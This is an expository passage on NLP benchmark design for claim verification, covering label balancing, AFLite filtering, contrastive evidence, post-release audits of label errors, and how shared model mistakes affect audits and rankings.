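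The effect on models was small. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on new test pairs where the cues couldn't help, and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's own development set. An older model, ESIM, gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER. Some loss on FEVER is expected, since the cues help on its development set. The small gains suggest that the cue phrases were only part of what made the new pairs hard.

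Balancing can also increase label noise. Suppose the true answers to 100 questions are 80 "yes" and 20 "no", and annotators get 5% of each group wrong. They record 77 answers as "yes", one of them wrongly, and 23 as "no", four of them wrongly. The error rate is then 1.3% among recorded "yes" answers and 17.4% among recorded "no" answers. Giving the two recorded groups equal weight raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 9%. The rarer answers are therefore the ones to check by hand before balancing.

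### AFLite

Balancing only works on cues that someone has listed. AFLite, an algorithm that first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), looks for predictable examples without a list. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
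2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly, remove the highest-scoring ones, and start again with the rest.

The process stops when too few examples score above a set threshold, or when the dataset reaches a minimum size. On SNLI, the strictest version cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. Accuracy on the development set changed as follows:

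| | Original | Random 92,000 training examples | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that the smaller amount of training data explains little of the drop. Repeating the filtering also mattered. When the researchers used one model and removed the most predictable examples in a single pass, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. But even with five sixths of the data removed, the hypothesis-only model stayed well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels, so part of the cue remained.

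QNLI is more relevant to conversion because its builders turned reading-comprehension questions into a two-way test of whether a sentence contains the answer. Filtering QNLI with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 16.0 points, from 93.7% to 77.7%. The accuracy of a model that saw only one part of the input fell by 4.5 points, from 63.9% to 59.4%. Most of the added difficulty must therefore have come from removing something other than cues in either part alone.

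AFLite's classifiers use representations of the whole example, so AFLite also removes examples that a model solves by reading both sentences properly. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard examples that are simply easy. The ten-point drop in human performance is also a concern. They measured human performance from the labels that five annotators had given each example, so individual annotators matched the recorded label less often on the examples that AFLite kept.

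In one test on artificial data, AFLite removed most of the examples whose labels the researchers had flipped. But they flipped labels only among examples that also carried an added cue, and if the cue matched the flipped labels, a linear classifier could have used it to predict them. The test therefore doesn't show that AFLite removes careless mistakes in an answer key, which come with no such cue. A good classifier would predict a different label from the one in the key, so AFLite would keep the mislabeled example.

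### Pairing claims with opposing evidence

Instead of removing examples, a builder can add evidence that reverses the label. Schuster and colleagues did this by hand for 239 FEVER claims. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence about a contrary, often fictional, fact. All four combinations became test items:

| | Evidence that Tim Roth is English | Evidence that Tim Roth is American |
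|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported | Refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once under each label, so every word and combination of words in it is equally common under both. Memory doesn't help either, because a model that knows Roth is English and ignores the evidence gets exactly two of the four right. FaVIQ's swapped answers don't prevent a model from benefiting from memory in this way.

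The leading FEVER system of the time fell from 81.8% on the original development set to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Two people labelled 285 of the 956 items and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases. Pairing removes claim-only cues by design, but wrong or doubtful labels can remain.

It can also leave a cue that depends on the claim and the evidence together. Of the 239 original pairs, 140 were refuted. Each new pair had the same label as its original, and combining an old sentence with a new one reversed the label. A program that recognised the new sentences could answer "refuted" when claim and evidence were both old or both new, and "supported" when they were mixed. It would be right on all four combinations for the 140 refuted originals and wrong on all four for the other 99, an accuracy of 59%. Starting with equal numbers of supported and refuted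 pairs would remove this advantage.

Writing fictional evidence for a large dataset is expensive. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) took opposing evidence from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a sales figure, for example, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but support different claims. Annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and judged that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each of these edits, they wrote two claims where possible, one supported by the old sentence and one by the new. The resulting VitaminC dataset also includes pairs in the style of the 2019 set, and has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs in total.

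The annotators had to avoid copying exact phrases and figures from the evidence, so they might write "more than 5 million" where the evidence gives 5.264 million. Otherwise, supported claims would share more words with their evidence than refuted claims would, a cue that a claim-only test can't detect.

A small ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when the researchers replaced the evidence with a contrasting version. With VitaminC added to its training data, it did so on 86%. A larger ALBERT model scored 87.1% on the 2019 symmetric set when trained on FEVER alone, and 94.8% with VitaminC added. The 87.1% is far above BERT's 58.3%, although the 2021 figure may include the original pairs as well as the new ones. Weak models may therefore have caused part of the 2019 drop.

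Tables should be easier to pair than text, because a builder can change a cell and recalculate. If the Harbour line had carried 11,930 passengers in 2023 instead of 15,930, the ferry company's total would be 85,930, and the claim of 90,000 would be false. With a database, the builder could change some rows and rerun the query. A mistake in the query would still affect the labels, and the changed numbers would have to look as natural as the originals.

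### The dispute over keeping what models fail

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that model failures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They object partly that selecting examples a model gets wrong rewards other models for being different from it instead of better. Suppose two models each judge 80% of 1,000 claims correctly and make independent mistakes. On a benchmark made of the first model's 200 errors, that model scores 0% and the equally accurate second model scores about 80%. A developer could aim for such a result by avoiding the first model's training data.

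They also object that the method removes claims the filtering model already gets right. If that model handles negation well, few claims that test negation will remain, and a later model that is bad at negation can score well. A benchmark should cover the whole task, including the parts that current models have mastered.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested several of these worries in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They applied AFLite to the evaluation sets of four datasets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary. AFLite chooses which examples to remove based on which ones the adversary gets right. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

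Stronger adversaries produced test sets that were harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary, especially on the two inference datasets. A model also did worse when the adversary had started from the same pretrained model. In those cases, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

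The most serious finding for label noise came from SNLI and MultiNLI, where five annotators had labelled each evaluation example. The stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that remained after filtering. The examples that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement throughout. Comparisons between models therefore depended on the most disputed labels, which is what the calculation predicts for filters that show models the evidence.

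Phang and colleagues note that model rankings should become less stable as scores approach chance, because a few examples can then change the order. Instability alone therefore doesn't show that the filter is biased. They add that some of the disagreement between annotators may reflect ambiguous examples rather than errors, and that a benchmark could keep these examples and score models against the spread of human labels. They suggest combining several adversaries so that filtering doesn't put any single model at the greatest disadvantage, but they don't expect this to solve the problem of disputed labels, because it appeared with every adversary.

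The objection about coverage applies less to claim-only sampling than to AFLite. Claim-only sampling doesn't remove a claim because a model read the evidence well, so it should keep more claims that test skills current models have. It still favours models whose guesses differ from those of the filtering models.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix the data directly. They suggest paying crowd workers extra for avoiding overused words, having experts add examples to fill gaps, and discarding or specially scoring ambiguous items. They also want larger test sets, because a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost more than a million dollars, which explains the appeal of filtering.

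*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) uses the term "circular analysis" for scoring models on items chosen with those same models' outputs. Using separate models for selection and scoring avoids this circularity, but may not make close rankings reliable. The paper describes an experiment by Zheng and Yang, who chose items using models from half of the developers and scored models from the other half. The overall ranking stayed similar, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than on comparable random selections of items.

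*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many fields, selected questions by model failure. Reviewers were instructed to discard any exact-match question that a model had answered correctly. They didn't have to confirm an answer if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close reading of 99 of the physics questions found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer in the key.

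Selection may not explain all 16. Almost any answer to an open question fails to match a wrong key, so nearly all questions with wrong keys pass the filter. If a model can solve a share *a* of the questions, filtering therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong key by about 1/(1 − *a*). If the models of the time could solve a tenth of the proposed questions, the filter raised the odds only slightly, and light checking of difficult answers is the more likely cause of the errors. If they could solve half, the filter doubled the odds. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, reports a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or key, which fits the idea that some of the apparent failures were correct answers.

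### Tests of filters from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of filters mostly use multiple-choice questions or questions about images, and hide the question or the image instead of the evidence. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this on image and video benchmarks. They prompted the language model Qwen2-7B with only the questions and answer options. They also trained it on four fifths of a benchmark's text and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had a score.

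Prompting and training gave different results. MMStar already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image. When prompted, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning in videos whose questions come mostly from templates. After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A filter based on prompting would have found almost nothing wrong with VSI-Bench, even though "2" was the answer to over half of its counting questions. A claim-only filter like CoverBench's has the same weakness because it also relies on prompting.

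Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic version, which repeatedly removed the most predictable questions of each type, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Filtering can therefore weaken shortcuts more than it weakens the intended test, but the hand-written rules removed over half the benchmark. The researchers warn that filtering can also create new patterns in the answers, and they didn't rerun their test on the reduced set.

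*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a filter that removes any question that a model answers correctly without the video in three different orders of the options. The filter removed 10.7% of the evaluation questions. On one of the filtered sets, the model scored 19.3% without the video, which is below chance. The paper treats this as expected, because the filter removes only questions that that model could already guess. It therefore measures shortcuts learned in later training against the model's score on the filtered questions rather than chance.

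The clearest evidence about stronger models comes from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026). Ovcharov used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Most options are statements of law that make sense by themselves, so choosing one without the question is much like judging a claim without its evidence. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed every question that it answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

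Other models then chose answers to the remaining questions, still without seeing the questions. Some models tend to choose the option in a particular position, so Ovcharov also calculated what each would score from that tendency alone. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose the first option 92% of the time, and that option was often correct.

| Model | Score from the options alone | Expected from position habit |
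|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% |

The filter found something real, because eleven of the twelve other models in the main test scored between 52% and 79% on the questions it had removed. But it couldn't remove anything that only a stronger model can detect. Ovcharov found no sign that the strongest models had memorised the exam, so they may have used their knowledge of the law. Similarly, a claim-only filter built with two small models in 2024 gives little assurance about the strongest models of 2026.

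The results also give a rough check on label noise. With the questions included, GPT-5.6 matched the official answer on 95.8% of 400 kept questions and 96.0% of 200 removed ones. If the filter had concentrated many wrong answers in the kept set, the first figure should have been noticeably lower. The filter probably had little effect of this kind because Haiku averaged only 38.3% from the options alone.

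Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from the options alone from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 questions, below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the new set as exploitable as the old one, since a model could reverse its choices. That is an overstatement for four options, at least for the simplest reversal, because a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%. The claim would hold for two labels, where a verifier that scored 16.8% could reach 83.2% by reversing every answer.

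Ovcharov advises builders to filter with several models from different vendors and accept a smaller benchmark. This should remove more cues, but the extra models can bring back the problem of wrong labels. If three independent models each answer 70% of claims correctly from memory, keeping only the claims where all three disagree with the label would raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to 40%. A builder who follows the advice needs to check the surviving labels by hand, and should report which models did the filtering and how much they removed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also screens out questions that models find too easy, but it names neither the screening models nor the number of questions removed, and acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is therefore unknown.

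## Checks of benchmarks after release

Most benchmark builders who filter their claims with models read too few claims to know how many wrong labels remain. Since 2024, other researchers have read more claims from published benchmarks. They usually use models to select which examples to read, which saves time but makes the results harder to interpret.

### How many claims to read

Jacovi and colleagues read ten random claims from each dataset, which is too few to support their conclusion that CoverBench has about as many wrong labels as the academic datasets it draws on. If a share *p* of a dataset's labels are wrong, ten random claims contain no wrong label with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 26%. Finding no wrong labels in ten claims is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound), and finding one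 is compatible with a rate of up to about 39%.

| Random claims read, none of them wrong | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Real datasets seldom produce clean samples of this size, so it is more practical to test whether the error rate is 5% or 10%. A sample of ten claims contains at most one wrong label 91% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and 74% of the time if it is 10%, so this result hardly favours either rate. A sample of 300 claims contains an average of 15 wrong labels at the lower rate and 30 at the higher. Someone who chooses 10% after finding 22 or more wrong labels, and 5% otherwise, will be wrong slightly less than 5% of the time, whichever rate is true.

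Seo and colleagues took about four minutes to check each claim by hand. At that speed, two people could each check 300 claims in 20 hours. This assumes that they judge every claim correctly, which is optimistic for long financial reports.

### The 2025 audit of 14 benchmarks

Seo and colleagues took claims from CoverBench, SciFact, HoVer and the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, a collection that mostly covers summaries and answers written by models. Before looking for wrong labels, they had Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its evidence and discarded those it found vague or subjective, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." They also dropped claims that copied their document almost word for word. The two filters removed about 45% of the claims. After balancing the labels, the researchers had 1,749 examples, which they checked in three steps:

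1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim against its evidence and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the recorded label.
2. GPT-4o-mini screened the reasoning with three separate prompts. They asked whether it covered every part of the claim, whether it fitted the verdict and whether each step was justified. This left 344 examples whose reasoning passed all three.
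3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

A manual review of 344 of the 1,749 examples found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68, the model was wrong. At the same 6.7% rate, a random sample of 344 would have contained only about 23 wrong labels, but it would have given an estimate of the benchmark's error rate, which this review can't.

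Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full source datasets. They had discarded many doubtful claims, which lowers the figure, and had changed the balance of labels, which could raise or lower it. They also left 1,405 examples unread, and some of those may have wrong labels.

The screening in the second step missed errors. One example lists 14 people who received a malaria vaccine, five of whom became infected, and six who received a placebo, all of whom became infected. The claim correctly gives the difference in infection rates as 0.643 (1 − 5/14). GPT-4o counted only 13 vaccinated people, calculated a difference of 0.615 and rejected the claim. Its reasoning passed all three prompts, and only the human readers caught the mistake.

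The human judgements are also open to question. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, and they reviewed many of the others before deciding. They could see the model's argument while they read, which may have swayed them, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but not to trust it fully. Some of the examples they called ambiguous look fairly clear. For instance, one document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and few readers would reject the claim that it is "around 198 pounds". Numerical cases like this made up 10% of the ambiguous examples, while 38% involved missing context, 30% unclear wording and 20% reliance on outside knowledge.

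### CoverBench's labels after the audit

The audit included 265 claims from CoverBench:

| | Entailed | Not entailed | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 134 | 131 | – |
| After | 139 | 99 | 27 |

The number of entailed claims could grow only if claims changed from "not entailed" to "entailed", so at least five did. More must have changed this way if any of the 27 ambiguous claims had been labelled "entailed" before. For example, if 14 of them had, at least 19 other claims must have changed from "not entailed" to "entailed".

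The shift from "not entailed" to "entailed" is consistent with the risk of using model answers as false claims, since an answer that differs from the key may be right. But it doesn't prove that this happened, because the published counts don't show which source each relabelled claim came from. The same shift also appears in datasets that weren't made from questions. In one set of news summaries, the number of entailed examples rose from 47 to 62. Across all 14 benchmarks, at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed the label from "not entailed" to "entailed".

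The prompt probably explains some of this. It allowed the four models to count a claim as supported if the document "strongly implied" it, even without explicit support. OpenAI's o1 accepted about 86% of the ambiguous examples as supported with that prompt, and about 60% with a stricter prompt and nine worked examples. With a lenient prompt, models will mainly flag claims that the original annotators rejected for lack of explicit support. GPT-4o also supplied some of CoverBench's false claims, so it would tend to give the same answer again, whether or not that answer was right.

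The audited claims are not a random sample of CoverBench either, because they had to pass a vagueness filter. In a separate trial on 100 claims, the filter removed 30, some of which may be clear when read with their evidence. The claim "The three lines carried 90,000 passengers" doesn't name the ferry company, but the table does. The researchers also removed duplicates from the CoverBench claims, which seems to explain why the total fell from 1,752 examples to 1,749.

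With worked examples in the prompt, o1 scored a macro-F1 of 75.1 on the 238 cleaned CoverBench claims. An appendix to the same paper gives 78.5 for what appears to be the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The appendix also gives 81.9 for o1 without the worked examples, and scores of 73.6 and 75.0 before the cleaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model Jacovi and colleagues tested, had reached 68.9 on the whole benchmark in October 2024. By any of these figures, o1 still misjudged roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cleaned claims, so the faults this audit could find explain only part of CoverBench's difficulty.

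### Error rates in other audits

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method with a stricter human check. Four models labelled 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts then judged the examples where the models' combined verdict differed from the recorded label, without seeing either label. In VitaminC, the dataset built from Wikipedia edits, the models disagreed with 17.5% of the labels, and the experts found 8.1% of the labels to be wrong. The models were right more often when they were more confident. When their confidence exceeded 95%, over two thirds of the disagreements were label errors.

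The experts had no separate category for ambiguous examples, so the error rates they reported probably count some of these as errors. In one example, the document describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee of 2016, and the claim is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original annotators rejected the claim and the experts accepted it. A reader could defend the original label by objecting to the unexplained "she" or to the present tense.

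In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) read every example that at least one of several leading models got wrong. Of 200 TabFact statements, they discarded 27 as badly written and corrected the labels of only 3. TabFact's main problem therefore seems to be unclear statements, which relabelling can't fix. The researchers also traced a nonsensical question in the reading test SQuAD 2.0, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", to a worker who had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable.

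Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reviewed the whole validation set of FOLIO rather than a selection made by a model. Each conclusion in FOLIO is true, false or undecided given a short story, and they corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%). FOLIO also translates its sentences into formal logic, so a theorem prover can work out each label independently. The prover disagreed with 18% of the recorded labels, mostly because the translations were faulty.

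| Dataset | Audit | Examples | Wrong labels | Ambiguous or badly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 benchmarks, after filtering | Seo and colleagues | 1,749 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| TabFact | Vendrow and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| VitaminC | Nahum and colleagues | 160 | 8.1% | not separated |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | Nahum and colleagues | 160 | 6.2% | not separated |
| MNBM (summaries) | Nahum and colleagues | 160 | 16.9% | not separated |
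| BEGIN (dialogue) | Nahum and colleagues | 160 | 21.2% | not separated |
| FOLIO | Brunello and colleagues | 202 | 8.4% | 17.8% of all 275 stories and conclusions |

Only the FOLIO figures come from reading every example, which Ho and colleagues also did with SciTab. In the other audits, nobody read the examples on which the models agreed with the recorded label, so the true rates of wrong labels could be higher. Sampling adds further uncertainty. Nahum and colleagues put the lower limit on this rate at 4.4% for VitaminC as a whole.

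The share of flagged examples that turn out to be wrong is a poor guide to a benchmark's overall error rate. Seo and colleagues found a share of 34%, and Nahum and colleagues found about 46%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports 23.8% and explicitly does not extend that rate to the full benchmarks. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate therefore "remains unmeasured". Its counting questions were checked least thoroughly, although counting is a common source of wrong answers in converted table claims.

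### What the claims require of a verifier

Correct labels don't make a benchmark a good test of reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch read 1,000 of the explanations, or reasoning traces, that GPT-4o-mini had written for claims from nine datasets, and sorted them into six kinds:

- finding a passage that directly supports or contradicts the claim
- interpreting something that the document only implies
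- noticing that the document lacks the information
- combining several passages
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a sequence of steps

Direct extraction was by far the most common across the 24,100 traces, but the datasets differed. About half of the claims in one set of news summaries required combining passages. Missing information decided fewer than 1% of the cases in that dataset and over 70% in another. The paper counts 27,988 uses of direct extraction, more than the number of traces, so the exact share is unclear. The paper may have counted some traces more than once or included traces that the researchers later discarded.

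They also tested verifiers on claims made from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A specialised 7-billion-parameter model and their own 1-billion-parameter model both scored close to chance. One of the claims is that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, which a verifier can check only by doing the calculation. Claims converted from questions can therefore require the kind of reasoning that the nine datasets mostly lack.

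A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what verifying a claim requires. In one trace, the verifier checks whether "Water boils at 100C" follows from a document that gives 212F. It writes that 100C equals 100F, then converts the temperature correctly and reaches the right verdict. All the traces for the main analysis came from one model, and another might have described its work differently.

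The larger problem is that Rao and Callison-Burch discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the recorded label, and didn't examine why it disagreed. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the error formula for verifiers implies that GPT-4o-mini judged about 82% of the claims correctly. Wrong labels would then make up about 20% of the discarded examples but only 1% of the rest. The traces therefore probably describe correctly labelled claims, but mostly ones that a small model from 2024 could judge correctly.

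### Rankings after correction

Corrections can change which verifier looks best. Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of their ranking and compared nine others. The top six scored as follows, in macro-F1:

| Verifier | Before | After | Rank | On the ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
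| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 → 6 | 7.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth. Its original lead over o1 was 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, but o1 led by 4.2 points after the correction, so that change is probably real. The drop from fourth to fifth is less certain, because only half a point separates MiniCheck from R1-Llama.

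Scores on the ambiguous examples against the original labels are far below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because benchmarks treat borderline cases differently, but the way the examples were selected could by itself produce such low scores. An example could enter this group only if at least one strong model had rejected its label with a convincing argument, and o1's answers tend to match those of such models. MiniCheck's reasoning is less like theirs, so it matches more of the original labels. If macro-F1 is treated as accuracy, about half of o1's gain came from removing these examples and half from correcting labels.

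An audit can favour models that resemble the one used to flag labels, even when every correction is right. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 wrong labels, and that two models each judge 80 of those claims correctly and make independent mistakes. Each model initially matches 20 of the wrong labels. The first model flags the 80 labels it disagrees with, and human readers correct them. It now matches all 100 labels, because it agrees with the 20 wrong ones that remain. The second model matches 68, made up of 64 corrected labels and 4 wrong ones. In a set of 1,749 examples, this difference of 32 labels would be 1.8 percentage points of accuracy.

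Leaving the flagging models out of the ranking avoids the most direct form of this bias, but similar models may still benefit. Sharing a developer with a flagging model doesn't seem to be the main cause. Qwen2.5 32B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose developers made none of the four flagging models, gained about 12 points each, almost as much as o1. But all three used the same lenient prompt as the flagging models, while MiniCheck did not.

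Nahum and colleagues found a larger change in ranking. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth of nine models, and GPT-4 rose from third to first. GPT-4's score is unreliable because it had helped flag the examples, but GPT-4o had not helped and its score rose by almost as much. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets and may have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

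### Mistakes that models share

Using several models helps catch wrong labels only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When a benchmark has only two labels, two models that misjudge a claim always agree, so their shared mistake can look like confirmation of a wrong label.

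Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a group of model judges. Their judges had to pick the better of two answers, which is a different task from claim verification. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *ρ*, the group provides about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten open models with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Frontier and open models shared few errors with each other, with a correlation of about 0.07. An auditor might therefore find more wrong labels by adding some weaker models, at the cost of more false alarms.

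If two flagging models each accept 20% of a benchmark's wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, both would miss 4% of the wrong labels. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 13%. For converted claims, the most worrying cases are those in which the models repeat the annotator's mistake, such as counting the same person twice in a database, as happens with BIRD. Vendrow and colleagues point out that ambiguous examples can also go unflagged if every model reads them the way the annotator did.

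Brunello and colleagues had read every logical translation in FOLIO, so they could measure how many faulty ones a model would have missed. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, approved about half of the translations, and over 97% of those were correct. It therefore approved at most about four of the 117 faulty translations. That is encouraging, but some of the faults were as obvious as a missing bracket, and a wrong total in a financial table may be harder to notice.

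Auditors can check for missed errors by reading a random sample of the examples that nobody flagged or read. If Seo and colleagues had read 100 of their 1,405 unread examples and found no wrong labels, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate among the unread examples would have been about 3%, or 41 more wrong labels. Adding the 117 they had already found would have given an upper limit of about 9% for their whole filtered set.
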